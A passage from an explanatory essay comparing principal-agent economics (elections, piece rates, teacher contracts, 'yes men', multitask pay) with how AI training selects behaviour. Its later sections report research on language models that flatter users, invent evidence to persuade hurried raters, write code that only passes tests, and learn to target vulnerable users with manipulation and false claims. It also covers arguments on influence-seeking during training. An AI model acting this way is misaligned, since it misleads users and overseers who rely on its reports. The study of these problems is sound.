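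Discipline improves first-term performance and selection improves second-term performance, so the two effects can cancel out in a comparison of the terms. Aruoba and colleagues found no significant difference in approval between first-term and second-term governors, and someone looking only at that comparison might have concluded that elections have no effect. The exact shares they report are less certain than the point about cancellation, because they depend on a model of how governors and voters behave and on approval ratings being a fair measure of performance.

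### Choosing agents who already agree

Mimicking is less of a problem if the principal can find agents who already want the right things. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that political scientists have concentrated too much on sanctions, which assume that representatives' interests conflict with those of their constituents. If a candidate already has the goals that a constituent wants, and a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, the constituent can elect her and put little effort into monitoring her. The more likely such candidates are to exist, the more sense it makes to put resources into choosing well instead of monitoring. Mansbridge thinks this approach works best when nobody can predict the decisions agents will face, and when agents are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly. A good measure of performance is also hardest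 to write under these conditions.

Sanctions and selection can also work over very different timescales. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) examines whether the power to replace politicians is enough to secure good government in the long run. In the model, some politicians always work and the rest are opportunists, who enjoy office but dislike effort. Each period, voters look at the incumbent's record and either keep him or draw a new politician at random. They can't see effort directly, and even a hard-working politician sometimes gets poor results.

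Voters can discipline politicians when effort is only a small burden, results reflect it closely and politicians care enough about the future. Even opportunists then work in every period in one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own). In other equilibria, opportunists go on taking office and shirking for ever. Voters in these equilibria sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely than the average politician to be a good type, because they expect an opportunist with a good reputation to shirk and a newly installed one to work. Which equilibrium a country ends up in depends on its political norms.

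When effort is too burdensome or too hard to observe, no equilibrium makes opportunists work all the time. Selection is then more reliable in the long run, because opportunists can't keep up the appearance of being good. Kartik and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, every opportunist eventually loses office, and voters eventually find a good politician and keep him permanently. Voters may be slow to dismiss anyone if they expect most newcomers to shirk, but an opportunist's results eventually make it so clear what he is that a newcomer looks better.

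The result depends on some politicians in the pool being good, and on politicians never changing type. It is also a long-run result, so it may not help the voters who live through the opportunists' terms.

### Piece rates and windscreens

A pay scheme can both make existing workers do more and change who wants to work at a firm. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that fits car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, after new managers arrived, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, which paid them for each job. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of this gain came from the same workers doing more, and the rest came largely from changes in who worked there. A 1996 version of the paper put the gain at about 36 percent and attributed more than half of it to the average worker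 producing more.

Lazear explains the change in the workforce with a model of who would want the job. Under an hourly wage with a minimum standard, everybody produces about the minimum. An able installer finds the work easy but earns no more than anyone else, so he may do better at another firm. Safelite's new scheme paid installers either their piece-rate earnings or roughly their old wage, whichever was higher. The least able installers could carry on as before, so they had no reason to leave, and the job became no more attractive to people even less able. Very able installers now had a reason to join and stay. Average ability and the differences between workers should therefore both increase, which fits what happened at Safelite.

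A piece rate can have this effect without the employer rejecting anybody, because people who know their own ability sort themselves by deciding where to work. The measure was also unusually close to what Safelite wanted, because a manager can easily count fitted windscreens. Economists' multitask model predicts that workers will neglect important parts of a job that are hard to count. Lazear wrote that the evidence shows that the method of pay matters, not that piece rates are always best, since hourly pay may be cheaper to administer and may produce better work.

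### Two contracts for Rwandan teachers

Safelite's figures come from a single company, before and after a policy change it chose itself. To separate a contract's effect on who applies from its effect on how they work more cleanly, a researcher would have to recruit people under one contract and then employ some of them under another. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) did this with primary school teachers in Rwanda in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*.

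The researchers compared two bonuses that cost the same on average. Under the fixed contract, every teacher got 20,000 Rwandan francs a year on top of salary. Under performance pay, the top fifth of teachers in each district got 100,000 francs, about 15 percent of annual salary, and the others got nothing. The ranking combined pupils' learning with the teacher's presence, lesson preparation and teaching practice. The researchers scored learning by comparing each pupil with others who had started at a similar level, to discourage teachers from concentrating on a few pupils.

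The first randomisation determined which contract applicants saw advertised. The researchers divided six districts into 18 labour markets by subject and advertised performance pay in seven, the fixed contract in seven and a mixture in four. After the districts had placed the new teachers, the researchers randomised again by school, assigning 85 schools to performance pay and 79 to the fixed contract. Some teachers who had applied for performance pay therefore worked under a fixed bonus, and vice versa.

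This second, unexpected randomisation separates the two effects. Teachers on the same contract face the same incentives, so any difference between those who answered different advertisements comes from who applied. If teachers answered the same advertisement but work under different contracts, any difference comes from effort. To keep disappointment from distorting the comparison, the researchers also gave every new recruit 80,000 francs for staying to the end of the year, so a teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but was put on the fixed contract could still get that much. Nobody turned down the new contract, and the researchers found no sign that the surprise affected teachers' behaviour.

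In the second year, performance pay raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort alone, and by 0.20 when selection was included. The difference of 0.04 is a small selection effect, and Leaver and colleagues claim only that teachers recruited with performance pay were at least as effective as the others. The effort effect averaged 0.11 standard deviations over both years. Teachers on performance pay were present 8 percentage points more often, from a starting level of nearly 90 percent, and scored 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale of classroom practice.

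Critics of performance pay had predicted that it would attract people motivated mainly by money. To test this, the researchers gave each teacher 2,000 francs at the start and asked how much to spend on notebooks and pens for pupils and how much to keep. Teachers recruited through the performance-pay advertisements gave away less. But they were no less skilled, judging by their college marks and a task in which they graded a pupil's exam paper, and they taught at least as well as the others.

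The advertisement therefore changed a trait that neither the bonus nor the employer measured, and the change did no visible harm. This may be because generosity in a short game with a small sum is a poor predictor of how someone will teach. It may also be because the ranking was broad enough that an ambitious teacher had to teach well to rank highly. The trial lasted two years, and Leaver and colleagues warn that a permanent policy might have different effects, for instance on who decides to train as a teacher.

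### Promoting the best salesperson

A firm may use a salesperson's record both to reward them in their present job and to choose them for a different one. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2018) examined the effects of this practice. The Peter Principle, named after a satirical book of 1969, holds that firms promote competent people until they reach a job they can't do. The data came from a company that makes software for calculating sales pay, and covered 53,035 sales workers at 214 American firms between 2005 and 2011. During that time, 1,531 of those workers became managers.

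Doubling a worker's sales raised the probability of promotion by 14.3 percent of its usual level. To judge the new managers, Benson and colleagues estimated how much each one changed subordinates' sales, after allowing for differences between the subordinates and for conditions at the firm that month. Doubling a manager's sales before promotion was associated with a 7.5 percent fall in each subordinate's sales.

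This negative relation could appear among managers even if selling and managing ability were unrelated in the workforce as a whole. A firm that favours high sellers will promote a poor seller only if that person has some other strength, such as a gift for leading people, so its managers who sold poorly will be unusually good at managing. Benson and colleagues corrected for this by using variation in how many people firms and industries were promoting at the time. A firm with many vacancies promotes people it would otherwise have passed over, which gives some information about how such people would have managed. The negative relation remained after the correction.

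Collaboration predicted managerial success better. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues became better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them. Benson and colleagues estimate that managers would have been 30 percent better, judged by their effect on subordinates' sales, if firms had used the available information only to choose good managers. They add that collaboration might stop being predictive if firms rewarded it, because workers could share credit with colleagues who had done nothing.

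The firms may still have had good reasons to promote on sales. If selling well leads to promotion, everybody who wants promotion has a reason to sell, including the many who will never get it. The extra sales may be worth more than the loss from having worse managers. It is also hard for a boss to alter a sales figure to favour a friend. If promotion depends on the boss's opinion instead, workers may learn to agree with him, as in Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men".

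Two patterns in the data support this explanation. Firms gave less weight to sales when the new manager would lead a large team, where a bad manager does more damage. They also gave it less weight when they already paid high commissions and bonuses, and so had less need of promotion as a reward. One would expect both patterns from firms that knew promoting on sales could produce worse managers and accepted this to keep the incentive to sell. Benson and colleagues do not rule out that some firms were making mistakes.

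### Laboratories that nobody meant to make worse

The workers in these studies knew about their pay or their prospects and could respond. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled a case in which selection alone changes how laboratories work. In their model, laboratories test hypotheses and publish the results. A laboratory that takes more care gets fewer false positives (findings that support a false hypothesis) but completes fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one replaces it, copying the methods of a laboratory with many publications but making small random changes. This represents how successful scientists train more students, who then run their own laboratories.

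Care declines in the model because careless laboratories publish more and so leave more successors, even though no scientist cheats or tries to work out what will advance a career. In one version, laboratories begin by detecting 80 percent of true hypotheses and wrongly confirming 5 percent of false ones. If one hypothesis in ten is true, 36 percent of their positive findings are false. At the lowest level of care the model allows, a laboratory wrongly confirms two-thirds of false hypotheses, and 88 percent of its positive findings are false. Replicating earlier findings and penalising laboratories whose results fail to replicate slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

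Smaldino and McElreath also looked at 60 years of surveys of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. For small effects it averaged only about 24 percent and did not improve over the period, even though methodologists complained about it throughout. This fits the model, but power would also have stayed flat if researchers had simply kept to old habits. The model does show that publication counts could damage methods without anybody intending it, so urging scientists to be honest might not help much.

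Safelite's piece rates attracted people who were already able installers, whereas new scientists in Smaldino and McElreath's model get their methods from the laboratories that selection has favoured. The measure therefore shapes the scientists' habits as well as their prospects, and this difference from Safelite matters for trained systems.

### How far this carries over to AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes an argument about trained systems that resembles the account of mimicking governors. He suggests that some of the policies tried during training might seek influence, as a corrupt official or a company obsessed with growth does. If such a policy understood its situation, it would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence later. Training would then not favour a policy with the intended goal over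 the influence-seeking one.

Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce a policy that seeks influence. He thought it might be common because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while few possible goals match the intended one. But training changes a model gradually, and might give it roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. If it did, giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless would only make seeming harmless their best strategy.

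The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that the large literature on principals and agents does not support this fear. Agents whose actions are partly hidden can earn "agency rents", meaning more than the principal would need to pay if everything were visible. Economists have found many things that increase the principal's losses, including noisy information about results and agents who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents increase these losses, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

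Carlier and Davidson replied to Hanson in 2020, arguing that Christiano's story doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for a long time and gradually build up influence, and the serious damage would come later, when they used it. Agency models measure what an agent gains while doing the job, but not what it does with those gains. For example, if a steward saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the model counts the wages but not the shooting.

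Carlier and Davidson also doubted that we could learn much about AI from the models. The models nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas many accounts of AI accidents depend on the system doing something nobody had thought of. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results greatly. They concluded that the literature neither contradicts Christiano nor gives him much support, though new models might help to estimate how much AI agents could earn.

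This answers Hanson's charge that Christiano's fear conflicts with economics, but it leaves open whether training favours influence-seeking. Employers often fail to foresee what their employees might do, and most survive it, so Hanson has a point that surprise alone need not be disastrous. His example of the young king has a different weakness. The king's way of choosing doesn't affect his advisers' characters, but a developer who trains a model on a score changes the model while judging it, so a bad score can create the kind of agent the developer wanted to avoid.

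This difference between employing people and training models is real but partial. Employees learn habits at work, and the young scientists in Smaldino and McElreath's model get all their methods that way. Reinforcement learning starts with a language model that already has tendencies from the text it learned from. On these grounds, Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue in *Of Models and Tin-Men* that a company using a pretrained model faces something like an ordinary agency problem. In their experiments, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task.

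We need experiments to find out how much reinforcement learning adds to what was there before. In the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied, the later one responded much more strongly to beliefs about the grader than the earlier one did. An employer can see something similar when a new recruit learns what the boss rewards. But the employer can't directly alter the recruit's preferences, and the recruit had a life and interests before taking the job.

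Much of the evidence about people also depends on choices that a model doesn't make. Able installers joined Safelite because they expected to earn more there, and the Rwandan advertisements worked by changing who applied. A model doesn't apply to be trained and can't leave for a better offer, so the share of the gain that came from selection in those studies is a poor guide to AI. The promotions of salespeople are closer to what a laboratory does when it picks a model for release, because someone other than the candidate makes the choice, based on a record from a different task.

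Sanctions carry over to AI systems even less easily. A governor works for re-election because she values office, and the threat of losing it would not motivate her otherwise. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Training, however, can change a model's behaviour without any threat.

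The problem of telling types apart that Ashworth and colleagues describe, by contrast, doesn't depend on where an agent's interests came from. If training brings every candidate model close to the maximum score on a test, the test no longer helps a developer choose between them, however different they are in other circumstances. A politician's misleadingly good record usually involves some calculation, as with the governors who work hard until they have been re-elected, but a model can have one without any calculation, as the CoinRun agent did.

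Kartik and colleagues' reassuring result is also hard to apply to AI. It assumes that a politician stays the same type throughout his time in office, so that his record eventually reveals his type. When a model misbehaves, its developer often trains it further instead of discarding it, so its earlier record is partly about a different system. AI agents fit Mansbridge's conditions for relying on selection well, since people want to give them open-ended tasks that are hard to supervise. But she also requires a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and a newly trained model has only its test results and whatever its developer can learn by examining it.

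## When the signal is an overseer's approval

Much delegated work can't be judged by a sales figure or an answer key, so the principal relies on an overseer, a person (or a model standing in for one) who assesses the work. An overseer can judge qualities that no test measures, such as tact or a clear explanation, but the judgement also depends on what the overseer already believes. An agent can therefore win approval by doing good work or by agreeing with the overseer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Economists had a theory of the same behaviour in employees long before language models existed.

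### Paying for agreement with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. This reason comes from the firm's need to motivate workers, so it exists even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery. *Why Yes Men*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the set-up. A boss needs to estimate some number, and the harder a worker works, the more accurately he can estimate it. The boss has her own, less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his estimate only by how close it is to hers.

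Suppose a worker has to report the cost of a new machine, in thousands of pounds, to his boss. His estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, hers has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4, and the two errors are independent. Nobody has any other information about the cost. His pay falls with the square of the gap between his report and her estimate. If he knows nothing about her estimate, his own is also his best guess at hers, so he reports it honestly. He also has a reason to study the question, because a more accurate estimate tends to be closer to hers.

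Now suppose he overhears a remark that hints at her estimate, with an error of standard deviation 5. His own estimate is 100, and the remark suggests that hers is 120. His estimate also predicts hers with an error of standard deviation 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so the two are equally good guides to her estimate, and he maximises his expected pay by reporting their average, 110. An honest adviser would report 100, or about 104 if he gave the remark its proper weight as evidence about the machine.

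The boss loses a lot of information when her employee shades his report. If he reported his estimate honestly, she could combine it with her own and cut the error in her final figure from 4 to 2.4. With a shaded report, she can cut it only to 3.3, even if she knows exactly how he shades it and corrects for that as well as possible. The remark also gives him less reason to study. His own estimate now makes up only half of the report, so a small reduction in its error variance raises his expected pay by only a quarter as much as before.

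The boss could pay more for closeness to make him study harder, but that would also give him more reason to find out what she thinks. Suppose his dislike of misreporting grows with the square of the distortion. If closeness and honesty matter equally to him, he reports 105. If closeness matters a quarter as much, he reports 102. On a fixed salary he reports 100 but has no financial reason to study. Weaker incentives therefore make him more honest but reduce his effort, and Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts altogether.

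In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. In the example, the boss could ask the worker for his own estimate and, separately, for what he has heard about hers. She could then average the two herself and pay him according to how close the average comes to her estimate. He would gain nothing by misreporting either number. But to weight the estimates correctly, the boss has to know how accurate each one is, and a rater who sees only a language model's finished answer doesn't know this.

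A boss in this model should hide her opinion until the report arrives. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) likewise found that a manager may do best to conceal information from a worker evaluating a project, because sharing it can weaken the worker's incentives. A post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

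People who use language models also often state their opinions in their questions, so the model doesn't have to infer them.

### How raters' tastes reach the model

A language model can become a yes-man without foreseeing any reward, because the reward model that grades it learned from raters' choices. To turn those choices into scores, most developers assume what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

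probability that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(score 2 − score 1)).

Under this assumption, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60 percent of the time, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Training at selection strength b then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power b. Suppose all agreeing answers score the same, all corrections score the same, and the model starts by agreeing 20 percent of the time. It will agree 56 percent of the time at b = 4 and 94 percent at b = 10, even though raters prefer the agreeing answer only 60 percent of the time.

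Shapira and colleagues define a policy's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the user's view across prompts in which the user signals a false belief. The user may state the belief or only imply it, for instance by asking why experts lie about climate change. If the model would make the same mistake without that signal, they count it as incompetence instead.

Under weak selection, the covariance rule implies that sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can produce this gap. If raters' preferences fit the scoring model, the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Averaged over all such pairs, the log-odds equal the difference between the two groups' average scores, so sycophancy begins to rise when the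 average log-odds favour agreement.

Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers are plausible and beat any correction 60 percent of the time, while the rest are absurd and lose 99 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09), so very weak selection reduces agreement. Stronger selection increases it, as with the bluffing answers earlier.

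Real preferences rarely fit a single scale. Raters may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if the raters' bias towards it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, suppose all the relevant probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The reward is then guaranteed to favour agreement if the raters' average log-odds of preferring it are above 0.22, equivalent to a preference of about 56 to 44.

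Raters who favour neither side of a debate may still reward agreement with whatever the user believes. The reward model will then learn to favour agreement, even from data that cover both sides equally. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this bias. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters would, but they did not test this.

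### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions from standard benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

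Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the proportion was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Corrections still scored higher on most prompts, and the overall effect of training depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the model agreed before training.

The figure is also less certain than it looks. The instruction to support the user may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

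They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by whether the reward model had favoured agreement or correction, and drew new answers from a different language model without instructing it to take either side. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. After reinforcement learning, the second model was also more sycophantic than before. These results support the link between the reward and the model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether human raters caused the tilt, because the experiment began with finished reward models.

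The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. For a given prompt the penalty is

(1/b) × log(average of exp(b × score) for agreeing answers / the same average for corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier case of a 60 to 40 preference, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the advantage of agreeing exactly. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one, in KL divergence, to the ordinary trained policy among all those that agree no more often than the starting model.

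The correction does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also needs a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not try the correction in training, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection by subtracting a similar signal.

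### What raters prefer

The best-known evidence about the raters themselves comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The paper examined about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. A language model labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, even after allowing for truthfulness and the other features. The paper also found that optimising the outputs of Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy.

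Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so a general preference for agreement could be harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between warranted and unwarranted agreement. Its grader, a language model, first assesses whether each of the user's claims is valid, refuted, unsupported, contested or impossible to check, then places the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Agreement counts as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The grader matched the majority label on 92 percent of 299 answers that three of the researchers had labelled.

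They applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena, which contains public votes on answers from different models, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The differences were much smaller for inappropriate agreement. The table gives the share of all pairs in which only one answer made each kind of mistake.

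| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the other answer did | Only the preferred answer objected inappropriately | Only the other answer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

When exactly one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair agreed inappropriately with the user, people chose it 55 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent in HH-RLHF and 50 percent in Community Alignment. People in Chatbot Arena disliked being wrongly contradicted much more than they liked inappropriate agreement. When exactly one answer objected to something the user had got right, they chose it only 26 percent of the time.

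Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair conclusion about the raters, but it is less reassuring about training. If a reward model reproduced the 58 to 42 preference in HH-RLHF and the answers were otherwise alike, training at b = 4 would multiply the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 3.6. A reward model also has to tell valid claims from invalid ones to learn that agreement is good only when it is warranted. If it can't, it may simply learn to give lower scores to answers that contradict the user.

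The preference also depends on who does the rating and what they rate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it by 2.3. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so their stronger preference here fits the conjecture that such raters reward agreement more. But HH-RLHF had a larger gap overall than Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in many other ways. Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement and the claim was valid or contested.

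Two other language models, used as graders in the same way, also rated preferred answers as more agreeable overall in every dataset. But the small differences in the table deserve some caution, because the three graders agreed only moderately on which individual answers were inappropriate, and the share they flagged ranged from 31 to 42 percent. The audit also did not train a model on the data, so it measures a possible cause of sycophancy but not the effect.

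### When approval and accuracy come apart

Approval also rewards real help. The audit supports this, since people often preferred agreement where the user was right. Whether training on approval makes a model more accurate depends largely on how many mistakes the raters notice.

Suppose every user states a belief along with a question, and 80 percent of these beliefs are true. Raters approve of answers that match their own beliefs. They recognise a fraction c of the users' mistakes and share the rest. A model that always agrees with the user gets approval except when a rater recognises a mistake, so its approval rate is 1 − 0.2c. The rate for a model that always gives the correct answer is 0.8 + 0.2c. The truthful model gets more approval only if raters recognise more than half of the mistakes. If the truthful model is right only 95 percent of the time, raters have to recognise at least 61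 percent.

A model that could predict which mistakes a rater will recognise would beat both. It would correct those mistakes, endorse the rest, and win approval every time. If c is 0.7, its answers would be true 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the model that always agrees. Accuracy could therefore rise during training even as the model learned to endorse every mistake its raters would not recognise. A developer who saw both approval and accuracy improve might not notice the problem.

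*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes models more accurate or only more convincing. People had between about 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried on them.

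The time limit mattered, because a person with a whole day might have found many of the errors. But developers need to judge large numbers of outputs quickly, and they increasingly want help with work that takes experts a long time to check. The higher approval in these experiments came from persuasion, which did not depend on any rater having an unusual weakness.

A model can also learn to treat some raters differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when this won approval, for example by encouraging a user's harmful habit or claiming that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and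 target them while behaving properly with the others.

The basic equation helps explain how so few users could have this effect. It applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals what kind of user wrote it, the model learns how to respond to it only from the scores that kind of user gives. A check that averages over all users would hardly register the change. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful outputs. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, occasionally producing subtler manipulation.

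That study used simulated users, so it shows that training can teach a model to find vulnerable users, but not how many real users would reward such treatment. There is some evidence of the risk from user feedback outside simulations, though. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Judges that are models

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model judgements, which need not inherit the raters' biases. But a judge model still needs criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether innocent-looking criteria can also encourage agreement.

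They began with about 3,600 values, such as thoroughness and empathy, from an existing catalogue of values in real conversations with AI systems. They selected 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony. They then had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, write marking instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony, for instance, favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Each value also had an opposite set of instructions, which played the value down and usually rewarded accuracy or candour.

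The researchers trained 41 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, using group relative policy optimization. Twenty copies had a judge that emphasised one of the values, twenty had a judge with the opposite instructions, and one had a neutral judge. After 1,000 training steps, they gave each copy the same 3,328 messages from invented users and used their own grader to measure inappropriate agreement.

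Each of the 20 copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart with the opposite instructions. The copies that emphasised a value averaged 39.88 percent, compared with 36.93 percent for their counterparts and 37.89 percent for the neutral copy. About two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap therefore came from higher rates in the copies that emphasised a value, and the rest from lower rates in their counterparts. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

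The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, and it was still growing when training stopped. This is what we would expect if training amplifies a consistent difference between judges. But the gap was modest given that the instructions sometimes openly rewarded agreement. The neutral copy's rate shows that most of the inappropriate agreement did not depend on emphasising any of these values.

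Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to produce an effect, so the result can't show how often ordinary marking instructions encourage sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as intellectual objectivity and realistic expectations. They also used one small model and one training method, and they warn that larger models or stronger KL penalties might weaken the effect. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a judge's instructions can influence how far a model gives way to users, and it supports replacing human raters only if somebody checks what the replacement rewards.

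### Knowing what the user thinks

The worker in Prendergast's model shades his report only when he has some clue to the boss's opinion, and he shades it more when the clue is better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar in 14 finished language models. They wrote messages that each contained a claim from an invented user, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message. Many commercial assistants get such information from stored profiles or earlier conversations.

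A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent from users who seemed open to it.

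Both findings fit the idea that training on approval leads models to use whatever information they have about the person. But the experiment tested finished models and did not vary their training, so the tendency could also come from human conversations in their pretraining text. The profiles were artificial and stated users' views unusually clearly, so the effect is probably smaller with real users.

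## When the signal is an automated test

Developers can avoid an overseer's biases by having a program grade the model's answers. The program can check a sum, as with 25 − (10 + 5) earlier, or run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. These graders have replaced human raters in much of the training behind reasoning models and coding agents because they can score millions of attempts at low cost, give identical answers identical scores, and don't give extra credit for a confident tone. The models that learned to persuade hurried judges with invented evidence would have gained nothing from it if the grader had only compared numbers.

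A test covers only what somebody thought to check. Say a developer wants a function that removes duplicate entries from a list, and writes five example lists to test it. A function that passes may still be slow on long lists, crash on an empty one, or be too badly written to maintain. It may even just store the five expected answers. A human reviewer would probably reject that function, but it passes the test just as a correct one would.

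### Paying for one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. For example, suppose a programmer can put effort a into new features, which the employer can count, and effort b into keeping the code easy to maintain, which the employer can't measure. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer. Each kind of effort costs the programmer half its square, for a total of a²/2 + b²/2. Pay only moves money from the employer to the programmer, so it doesn't affect their combined net value.

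If the employer could pay 1 for each unit of both, the programmer would work until the next unit of each cost as much as it earned, at a = 1 and b = 1. The work would be worth 2 and cost 1, for a net value of 1. If the employer can pay only for features, at a rate s, the programmer chooses a = s and b = 0. The net value is then s − s²/2, which is highest at s = 1, where it equals 0.5. The best contract that pays only for features therefore produces half the net value of paying for both.

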